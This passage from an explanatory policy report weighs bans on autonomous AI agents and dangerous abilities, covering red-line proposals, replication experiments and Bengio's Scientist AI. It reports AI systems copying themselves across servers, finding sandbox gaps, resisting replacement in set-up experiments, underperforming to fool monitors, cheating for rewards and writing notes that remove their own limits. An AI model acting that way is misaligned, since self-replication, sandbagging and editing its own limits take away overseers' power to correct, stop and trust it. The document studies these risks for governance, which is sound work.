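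The test began on a Monday morning, and for nearly a day Remote Agent controlled the probe and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reported that on Tuesday the program failed to shut down the engine when it should have, because the part that issued commands had stalled. The team found the bug, and on Friday Remote Agent made a new plan and flew the probe for six more hours. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) declared the experiment a success.

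Nicola Muscettola, a member of the team, told the trade journalist McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. If conditions in flight had matched those on the ground, 3,000 clean runs would have made the team 95% confident that the bug appeared less than once in a thousand runs. It appeared on the first day in space. So a machine that people can't watch needs other protection besides testing beforehand. Deep Space 1 was safe partly because the rest of the craft still worked after one program failed, and people on the ground could take over, though not instantly.

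### Supervising an agent and bounding it

People tend to use the phrase "human oversight" for two different ways of controlling an agent. They can supervise it while it acts, getting information in time to change what it does next. They can also limit it before it acts, by fixing where it can go, what it can use, how long it can run and what will make it stop. Mars rover operators supervise very little during a drive, but they set many limits beforehand and review each drive before planning another.

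Bounding works better for some machines than for others.

| Machine | What people can fix in advance | What it can do if something goes wrong | Who suffers if the limits fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | Route, no-go areas, tilt, slip | Stop and wait | Its owner |
| Vehicle under ice | Route, depth, duration | Turn back, if it still can | Its owner |
| Ship's automatic gun | When it is on, and what speed and direction count as a threat | Hold fire, which exposes the ship | Anyone nearby, and the crew |
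| Automatic cyber defence | Which connections it may cut | Restore them, or call staff | Anyone who relies on them |

Engineers can make a rover stop whenever they are in doubt, because a parked rover is safe. A ship's automatic gun has no safe state, because a wrong shot and a missed one can both kill. During the Gulf War in 1991, the automatic gun on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy material launched by the battleship *Missouri*, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*.

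The rover's pattern suits general-purpose agents poorly. Most of what can go wrong on a drive involves tilt, slip or position, which instruments can measure. There is no such short list for an agent with a browser and an email account. A rover also doesn't search for ways around its slope limit, whereas OpenAI's agents found gaps in their sandboxes in July. Limits on agents like these have to withstand a search for ways around them as well as accidents.

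### What a ban would have to say

A rule that a human must be able to intervene in real time would forbid the Perseverance rover and any vehicle that works under an ice shelf without a cable to its operators. People who want to ban fully autonomous agents are very unlikely to want this, since the rover meets none of the four tests of full autonomy. A ban on agents with open-ended goals and unlimited means would allow the rover but forbid the agent that pays for its own servers.

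The harder case is a future probe that Anthropic imagines descending through the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa and charting its own course through the ocean below. Signals to Jupiter take more than half an hour at best, and they might not get through the ice at all. Nobody could list the probe's goals in advance, because its purpose would be to find things nobody expected. The probe's means would still be extremely limited, with one body, one power supply and no way to acquire more.

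A ban based only on whether an agent's goals are open-ended would stop that mission for little gain in safety. It makes more sense to base the rule mainly on the agent's means, which are also easier to check. An inspector can look up a spending cap or a list of network permissions, whereas two inspectors could disagree about whether "look after the household's money" is open-ended. But a capable agent may acquire more means, so the rule would have to cover what an agent can obtain as well as what it has at the start.

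Under a rule of this kind, a company may leave a purchasing agent alone for three days, as NASA may with a rover, provided that the agent can't spend more than the company could afford to lose or do anything irreversible to other people. Someone who favours full autonomy could cite the rover as a precedent, but it supports only leaving bounded machines alone, not giving up control of them.

### Could the work wait?

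Opponents of autonomy can reply that nobody is forced to run a machine they can't supervise, because they could do the task more slowly or not at all. This is largely true even of Mars. NASA could let Perseverance drive only as far as planners can see in its latest pictures. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity used autonomous driving for less than 7% of their distance. Rankin and colleagues compare the fastest 5 kilometres that each rover ever drove:

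| Rover | Martian days |
|---|---|
| Perseverance | 31 |
| Opportunity | 96 |
| Curiosity | 240 |
| Spirit | 594 |

Autonomy doesn't account for the whole difference. Curiosity had damaged wheels, and Perseverance's scientists gave up most of their observations to make the trip quickly. But the comparison suggests that closer supervision would delay NASA by months rather than make the mission impossible. NASA accepts the extra risk to save time, and since a failure would destroy only its own rover, that decision is NASA's to make.

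Slowing down or staying connected is possible in many other settings too. Some under-ice vehicles trail a cable, which restores the link but shortens their range. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to catch up with trading algorithms. In cyber defence, a company can automate only the containment step, such as cutting off an infected computer, and leave staff to decide what to do next. Slowing down is hardest for the warship, because the attacker chooses the missile's speed. Its captain could stay out of range, but a navy that always did so would be giving up the area to the enemy.

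Developers usually choose how fast commercial agents work and how many run at once. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents at once, but it could have run only as many as its staff could watch. A company may say that its rivals won't slow down, but that is a reason for a rule that binds them all rather than for exempting one. A developer that wants permission to run agents unsupervised because people are too slow should have to show what it would lose by running fewer agents or making them wait.

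## Could dangerous abilities be banned instead?

A rule that limits the means an agent may use has to specify which means are forbidden. Several groups of scientists and campaigners have tried to do this by listing abilities that no AI system should have, without restricting autonomy in general.

### Three lists

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. Its first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create a new system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help. The other four cover unduly gaining power, substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks, and consistently misleading designers or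 regulators about any of these.

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computing. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but leaves the list to scientists and diplomats. Examples on the organisers' website include a ban on building systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and a ban on systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. The second is close to a ban on full autonomy in the narrow sense.

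Experts agree more readily on areas of risk than on specific limits. The organisers say the same six areas, including loss of control, came up at every workshop they held. But the people who discussed the red lines in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) did not fully agree on them. In late November 2026 the UN was still urging countries to work towards a common framework, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, so governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline.

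*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of workshops with faith groups, labour unions, conservative broadcasters and AI researchers, and its signatories range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice. One of its 33 principles would prohibit designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The declaration would also prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It does not ban highly autonomous systems, but asks for independent review before anyone develops one that people might not be able to control.

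| | IDAIS statement | Global Call's examples | Pro-Human Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Only with human approval and help | Only with explicit human authorisation | Never by design |
| Improving itself | Only with human approval and help | Same, if the improvement is significant | Not autonomously |
| Resisting shutdown | Not named | No system that people cannot stop at once | Never by design |
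| Earning its own money | Only as an undue gain in power | Not named | Not named |

In a poll conducted for the declaration, 76% of 1,004 likely American voters agreed with the principle about replication, self-improvement, shutdown and weapons. The question covered all four abilities at once, so the result does not show what voters think about any one of them.

### Replication

To copy itself, an agent has to get the model's weights (the file of parameters that training produces), its scaffold and its instructions onto another computer and run them there. Anyone who wants to stop the agent then has to find and switch off every copy, not just the original. An agent that uses a closed model such as Claude normally can't copy itself this way, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. It can copy its scaffold elsewhere, but the developer can still close the account it uses to reach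 the model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the component skills, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. AISI's staff still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and the models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access.

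AI Security Institute staff also explain that a model that can't do all of the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that passes them all may still be unable to. If replication took four independent stages and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a server, steal a login and install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts, and a smaller and newer Qwen model in 16 of 48. These figures leave out the runs in which a model refused, which the larger Qwen did 77 times. Anthropic's models copied Qwen's weights, since they could not reach their own:

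| Model | Released | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 |

In one demonstration, an agent on a computer in Canada copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction. But the targets were easy because each had one planted weakness, no defences and a processor powerful enough to run the model.

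The agents were also following the researchers' instructions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves after learning that they would be replaced, but the experimenters had set up those situations.

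Even a low success rate can be dangerous. Suppose each copy makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Each copy then produces np new copies on average, so the number of copies grows if np is greater than 1. When each copy had to launch the next attack itself, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, 17 attempts per copy would be enough for growth. Real servers are much harder to break into. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, each copy would need more than a thousand attempts, but that may not be many for software. Finding copies quickly therefore matters as much as protecting servers well.

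Starting a sub-agent should not count as replication. Coding agents often give part of a job to a sub-agent, which is usually another session of the same model on the same account. The IDAIS red line includes exact copies, so on a literal reading it would require human approval for each one. But these sessions end when the operator closes the account. A better test is whether the copy would keep running after the original's operator withdrew all the access they had given it. Under this test, sub-agents would not count, and neither would the extra copies of a customer-service agent that a company's software starts on a busy day. A copy would count if an agent ran it on a second hosting account, opened with its employer's password and without the employer's knowledge. Large numbers of sub-agents can still do harm, as OpenAI's 1,200 agents showed, but the obvious remedy is to cap their number.

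### Self-modification

"Improving itself" covers changes with very different consequences.

| Change | What the agent alters | With the boots | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | Text it will read in later sessions | Records that the customer takes a size 43 | A false or planted note misleads it later |
| Scaffold edits | The software that carries out its actions | Adds a tool for tracking parcels | It can remove its own limits |
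| Retraining | The model's weights | Trains on past returns to win more refunds | Earlier safety tests no longer apply |
| Recursive self-improvement | The design of its successors | None | Each generation arrives before people have checked the last |

Saved notes are too useful to ban, and most are harmless. But changing the notes can have the same effect as editing the scaffold. If the scaffold requires approval for every payment unless the notes record that the customer has waived it, the agent can remove the check by writing a waiver into its notes. A practical rule would let agents edit anything except their own limits, which someone else would store where the agents can't change them. The bank's £500 cap is a limit of this kind.

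Retraining has harmless forms too. An email provider's spam filter may retrain itself every night without anyone approving it, and the IDAIS wording would forbid this if read literally. The *Global Call* avoids this problem by applying only to significant improvements, but someone has to decide what counts as significant.

Supporters of bans worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) argues that, unlike human-led retraining, it could outpace evaluators, regulators and institutions. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports one developer's warning that misalignment in today's models could compound with each generation until humans lose control. Nobody had achieved a fully autonomous version by late November 2026, according to Business Standard, though developers are increasingly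 automating their own research.

Campaigners disagree about how much recursive self-improvement to prohibit. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) opposes only the "fully-automated" kind that people cannot monitor and halt. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants companies to limit recursive self-improvement now. Brakel (2026) supports him in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* and would keep the limit until researchers know how to make the process safe. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to set a common threshold that independent experts can verify.

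A ban that applies only to full automation would come too late. Under the formula for checking time, if AI does a share a of the research in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − a). That factor is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The real figures would be lower because experiments take time to run and computing power is scarce, but most of the time for checking each generation would still be lost before research was fully automated. A company could also avoid the ban by keeping one person to give formal approval.

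A threshold based on speed would avoid both problems. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework includes one, which treats self-improvement as critical if, among other triggers, a model can sustain progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Outsiders would need the company's records to check this, but they would not have to argue about how autonomous the process was.

### Self-funding

None of the three lists includes the ability to earn money, even though the simplest way to stop most agents is to stop paying for them. To fund itself, an agent has to earn money, hold it and spend it on the computers it runs on.

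An agent can easily hold money. A user can connect it to a bank account, which the bank can freeze, or to a cryptocurrency wallet, which may not involve a bank. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and software can store that key. An agent could earn money by selling code, running a shop, trading or cheating people. It could then pay a hosting company by card, or in cryptocurrency if the company accepts it.

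Developers are making some of these steps easier. AISI staff examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions rather than only read data. The staff relied on the listings and did not check whether each tool worked as described.

The best-known trial of an agent earning money is Anthropic's Project Vend. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. It gave too many discounts and sold metal cubes at a loss, and the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The shop did better later in the year with newer models and better tools. But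 its revenue did not have to cover the cost of running Claude, and Anthropic could have closed it at any time, so the experiment tested whether an agent could hold and earn money, but not whether it could fund itself.

The missing step does not involve large sums. If a computer that can run a small open-weight model costs $2 an hour, the agent needs $1,440 every 30 days to keep running. Each additional $1,440 would pay for another copy for the same period.

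Earning enough to cover its hosting bill doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous. Trading programs have made money for their owners for decades, and the owners can switch them off. The danger depends on whether a person or a bank can freeze the money. A rule could therefore let agents earn and spend but forbid anyone to give an agent sole control of an account.

### Why the combination matters

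An ordinary agent depends on people to keep its computer running, to decide what its software may do, and to pay its bills. If it stops depending on them for one of these, the other two still give people some control. Copies that have no money have to run on stolen computers, whose owners may notice. Copies that can't change share the same weaknesses, so a method that detects one should detect the rest. An agent that earns its own money but can't copy itself runs in one place, and the hosting company can cut it off.

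An agent that can copy itself, change itself and pay its own bills can keep running without anyone's consent. It can rent computers, move to another host when one closes its account, and alter itself once investigators learn to recognise it. If its copies differ slightly and some last longer than others, most later copies will descend from the ones that were hardest to find or shut down. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI's agents had no ambition to take over, but agents that copy and change themselves could come to persist without any ambition or wish to survive.

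Such an agent could still be stopped. Hosting companies can demand identification, investigators can trace many cryptocurrency payments, and computers powerful enough to run a strong model are scarce. But people would have to track the agent down, whereas earlier they could have just switched it off.

### How a ban on abilities would work

A bug-fixing agent, a customer-service agent and a Mars rover can all do their jobs without copying their weights to computers their operators don't control or paying their own hosting bills. Banning this combination would therefore rule out far fewer useful agents than banning agents that write and run their own code. The ban would outlaw the agent that pays for its own servers, but it would miss some harms, such as a personal agent emptying its owner's bank account. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly a break-in, which the IDAIS red line on cyberattacks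 covers better.

Replication is also easier to test for than autonomy, because an evaluator can put a model in a sandbox and see whether a working copy appears. But the test assumes the model tries its best. AISI's staff found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. They searched more than 2,700 transcripts of their own tests and found no sign of models planning to do this unprompted, though their methods could have missed it.

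The harder problem is that nobody has to build these abilities on purpose. Air and colleagues used general-purpose models. To copy itself, an agent has to find weaknesses in software, move large files and set up a server, and companies pay for agents that can do all of these things. The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on its wording. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* covers systems designed to replicate, so a developer whose model turned out to have the ability could claim to have complied. The IDAIS wording covers any system that can replicate without human help, and the experiments of May 2026 suggest that several models on sale or free to download already could, at least against easy targets. Applied strictly, this wording might ban most of the strongest coding models.

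Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is only a partial answer, since people can cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Banning particular combinations of model, tools and access would be more workable. A company could sell a model that knows how to set up a server, but nobody would be allowed to run it with unsupervised access to its own weights, an open network and money that no person can freeze. The IDAIS scientists would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. This requirement suits closed models better than open-weight ones, because once the weights are public, the developer can't control what access the model gets.

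Some people would ban superintelligence itself instead of listing dangerous abilities, because a superintelligent system could escape control without using any ability on the list. But a developer would probably have to automate much of AI research before building such a system, so a limit on recursive self-improvement would apply earlier, and to something evaluators can already measure.

### Laws and company policies

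No major AI law bans any of the three abilities. The EU's AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring, but its preamble describes models that copy themselves or train other models as a risk for the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce. California's 2025 law on advanced models requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, but does not forbid building such a model. Ordinary criminal law covers a person who deliberately sends an agent to break into a computer and install itself, but it is hard to apply when nobody intended the break-in.

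More than 20 national leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September 2026. The call isn't binding and sets no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

AI companies have loosened their rules on autonomous replication while their models have become better at it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy first treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies' limits on hacking and self-improvement cover some of the component skills, but neither limit would stop an agent that rented a server.

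OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to a ban on recursive self-improvement. If a model reached the critical level for this ability, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This is a conditional pause, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level and which safeguards are adequate.

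## Could powerful AI be built without autonomous agents?

Bans on dangerous abilities are based on the assumption that developers will keep building agents. Some researchers doubt that they need to. If AI could find new medicines and answer hard questions without acting on its own, society would lose little by giving up fully autonomous agents, and the case for not building them would be much stronger.

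### Tools, services and two out of three

The simplest alternative is a "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea in 2011 with the example of Google Maps, which works out several routes, scores them and shows the driver the best one. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculating from the acting and leave the acting to a person. This history comes from Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the best-known criticism of the idea.

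Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea to the whole economy under the name "Comprehensive AI Services". He suggested that a large collection of AI services, such as one that translates contracts and another that designs chips, could together provide general intelligence. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources. The agents that worried Drexler's contemporaries would instead pursue open-ended goals indefinitely. Drexler expected people to build some agents too, but denied that progress depended on them.

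Companies have trained a few general models and adapted them to thousands of tasks, whereas many readers of Drexler's proposal pictured a separate model for each task. His definition of a service still works, but it is broad enough to include many agents. An agent that returns a pair of boots within fifty steps is a service, and so, roughly, is a Mars rover on a planned drive. The proposal therefore supports building bounded agents more than it supports building none.

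A stricter proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems with any two of these, such as a driverless taxi, which is autonomous and good at its job but can only drive, or a chatbot, which can discuss anything but does nothing by itself. He would ban systems with all three until their developers could guarantee that they were secure.

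All three properties come in degrees, so someone has to decide what counts as "high". A coding agent that works for hours on whatever its user asks already has a fair amount of each. The rule is also easiest to break with the chatbot, which has two of the properties and can gain the third with a little extra software.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel on AI, has the most developed alternative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals in the world. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its designers would make it as intelligent as possible while restricting its actions and keeping it from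 acquiring goals.

They want scientists to use it for research, including research on how to build still more capable AI safely. They also want to use it as a guardrail that checks what an agent is about to do. Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old database. The theory that fits the records best, with a weight of 90%, is that nobody uses the database, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A second theory, with a weight of 10%, is that the payroll still depends on it, and then the chance is 90%. The system combines the theories in proportion to their weights:

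0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.09.

A 9% risk would probably be enough to block the deletion, but a system that relied only on the theory it rated most likely would have allowed it.

The hard part is training such a system without accidentally giving it goals. Bengio blames two features of current training. Models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for answers users like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both.

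First, the developers would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. An advertisement for waterproof boots would become a record that the manufacturer wrote, on a certain date, that the boots were waterproof. The system would then have to estimate whether they are waterproof, perhaps using customers' complaints as well as this record. It would learn to explain why sellers make such claims rather than to imitate them.

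Second, training would never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts of bank failures came true could do well by publicly naming weak banks and causing runs on them. Bengio's predictor would learn only from a fixed set of past data. It could still predict the effects of its own forecasts, but training would not push it toward any particular effect.

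The 2026 paper turns this into a mathematical safety case. A predictor is "dangerous" if it would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit even with a guardrail in place. The chance that training produces one is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target about equally well, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a hundred million, it would be at most 10%, which is too high to be reassuring.

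Nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. But neural networks generalise, so a single error learned in training could lower the danger estimates on thousands of related questions at once. Bengio's team argues that C is small because training does not reward harmful consequences, though they accept that it could accidentally favour dangerous predictors. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows which two quantities someone would have to measure.

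The guardrail also has a weakness, because it compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it and so assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. That assumption holds for the database but not for a ship's gun facing a missile. The guardrail also compares the risks in log-odds, which track their ratio more closely than their difference. With a threshold of 1, it would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% and release one that raised it from 20% to 22%, although the second adds more than twice as much risk. Designers would need a much lower threshold wherever the danger was already high.

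### Why tools might not stay tools

Gwern gives two reasons why people will choose agents over tools, the first of which is economic. Human checking limits how much faster a job can get, which is crippling in a business such as high-speed trading. People also want results more than advice. A traveller would rather arrive without driving than get good directions from Google Maps.

Human approval can also eventually make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the strongest players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes were deciding more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

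Gwern's second reason, which is more original, is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns faster when it chooses what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a glue fails. Testing random temperatures would take about a thousand attempts, while always testing the middle of the remaining range would take about ten. Gwern finds the same advantage in systems that choose which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design their own networks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

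He also gives a short proof that, with enough training data, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Tools would therefore be both less useful and less intelligent than agents, and anyone who used only tools would fall behind.

The proof is sound within its limits, but the case for tools doesn't rest on their performing better than agents. The important question is the size of the performance gap, and many of the "actions" on Gwern's list don't affect the outside world. A question-answering system can concentrate on part of its input or compute for longer without being able to send an email. AlphaGo improved by playing inside a computer, and the resulting program only suggested moves, which a person placed on the board. A developer could likewise train a system through millions of choices in a simulator and still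 sell it as a tool.

That reply works better for Aguirre than for Bengio, because Aguirre's rule limits what the finished system does. Bengio objects to the training itself, since he thinks rewarding a system for results gives it hidden goals. His predictor therefore could not use the method that made AlphaGo superhuman. It could still choose the next test of the glue, because a system that can estimate its own uncertainty can work out which experiment would be most informative. Having a person run each test would be manageable for ten tests, but it would severely slow a laboratory that ran ten thousand a day.

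Training a model only to predict may not prevent it from having goals either. Gwern thought this danger was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate an agent. Bengio's separation of facts from claims is meant to prevent this, but the 2026 paper describes what the separation must achieve without giving a procedure for achieving it.

### From predictor to agent

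Even a predictor with no goals can become the core of an agent. Someone could ask it which message is most likely to get a refund from a shop, send that message, add the shop's reply to the question and ask again. The loop as a whole pursues a goal. Bengio's 2025 paper acknowledges this and relies on security measures and the law to deal with people who do it. *Tools want to become agents*, a LessWrong post, describes a subtler route. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, the tool itself may be the most useful of them, so the best plan could be to put it in charge.

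Bengio isn't trying to eliminate agents altogether. He founded the non-profit LawZero to build Scientist AI, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents built on top of the predictor as a current direction of research. The safety case covers the predictor and explicitly excludes those agents. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail could even help companies replace human reviewers, because it could do the job better than a tired person.

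Bengio said when he launched LawZero that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He hoped a successful demonstration would persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the strongest models. The cost of this safer system would come on top of the cost of the agents.

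### What has happened since 2025

LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Bengio said he was now very convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals, but acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents. The safety case followed in July and proposes experiments to test its assumptions, but LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. In one of its studies, researchers interfered with how existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters internally processed a sentence, and the models could tell which sentence was affected. That may matter for whether models can notice that they are in training, but it doesn't test the predictor.

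After the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio told CBS News that he now expected things to go wrong sooner. LawZero had therefore turned to shorter-term goals, mainly finding a way to train AI without leading it to cheat for rewards. Bengio compared current methods to rewarding drivers for arriving early and then putting speed detectors on the road, which teaches them where the detectors are.

Gwern's prediction about competition has held up well so far. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024, after developers began rewarding models for sequences of actions that solved a problem. OpenAI has since found that models had seen some of the test problems before, so part of the rise may not be real. Developers are also building agents for science, where Bengio's system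 ought to have its best chance of competing. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent, unrelated to Bengio's Scientist AI, that can take a project from an idea to a finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop, which has a lower standard than the conference itself. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports early systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to choose the next ones.

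None of this shows that a predictor trained at the same scale would do worse, because nobody has reported training one. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text, before anyone rewarded them for actions, which suggests that prediction can teach a model a lot. The July attack also supports Bengio's diagnosis, since those agents were pursuing a high score. For now, the answer depends on which benefits people want. A tool could suggest a new drug, and the suggestion would provide most of the value. It could not take over a customer's paperwork, because the customer would still have to carry out each step.

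### Limiting capability instead

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by Aguirre's institute on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The accompanying text describes superintelligence by its capabilities, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", without mentioning autonomy. Almost 65,000 people, including Bengio, had signed by the time of a later Future of Life Institute newsletter.

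The two approaches from the same institute would allow different machines.

| | Aguirre's combination of three | Statement on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Allowed, because it isn't general | Allowed |
| Agent of modest ability that pays for its own servers | Allowed, because its intelligence isn't high | Allowed |
| Question-answerer that beats everyone at every cognitive task | Allowed, because it isn't autonomous | Forbidden |
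| The same system acting by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |

They disagree on the third row, where the statement's position is stronger. Running a system of that ability in a loop would make it a superhuman agent, and people might follow its advice without checking it. But the statement would also forbid a Scientist AI that became superhuman at everything, even if it had no goals. Bengio can consistently support both the statement and Scientist AI, because the prohibition would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and a weaker Scientist AI might help them find out whether it is.

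Neither rule covers the agent in the second row, the one that opponents of full autonomy have the most reason to forbid. The statement would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the agents involved could break into a company without outperforming everyone at everything.

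## What do the leading developers intend?

No government has adopted Aguirre's rule or the prohibition on superintelligence, so the companies that build the strongest agents still largely decide how autonomous to make them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published their aims, asked the whole industry to slow down, and at times stopped some of their own work.

### The targets

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the company's goal, artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the nearer term, OpenAI aims to automate its own research. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

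The intern is semi-autonomous. People choose its tasks, and over six months they had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The researcher is harder to classify. OpenAI wants it to work under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. Both descriptions can be true, just as a university can let professors choose their research questions and still close their laboratories. By the goals test, an agent that set its own questions would be most of the way to full autonomy, and whether people kept effective control would depend entirely on the supervision. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output between January and August, so the automated researcher would take over the decisions with which agents have the least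 experience.

OpenAI calls progress towards aligned recursive self-improvement important to its mission. It admits it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely, and says the benefits of automated research don't by themselves justify doing it rapidly.

Anthropic's June essay *When AI Builds Itself* describes three possible futures. According to The Decoder, the trend stalls in one and AI reaches full recursive self-improvement in another. In the third, which Anthropic thinks it is heading for, people keep setting the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would then be responsible for the output of 100 to 1,000 workers. That would leave about five minutes a day per worker at the low end and 29 seconds at the high end, so people could still choose goals but could not review the work.

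Anthropic says Claude already "leads" about a quarter of its AI research under human supervision. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so that figure may be too high. The steep rise since February is more informative, because any bias in Claude's favor would presumably have raised the earlier ratings too.

Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, goes much further and says its goal is the full automation of all work. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train agents. Read literally, "all work" includes checking, managing and stopping agents, so no employee would be left to supervise them. Owners and governments might still be able to switch the agents off, but they would depend on other agents to tell them when.

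| Stated aim | What people would still do | Is it full autonomy? |
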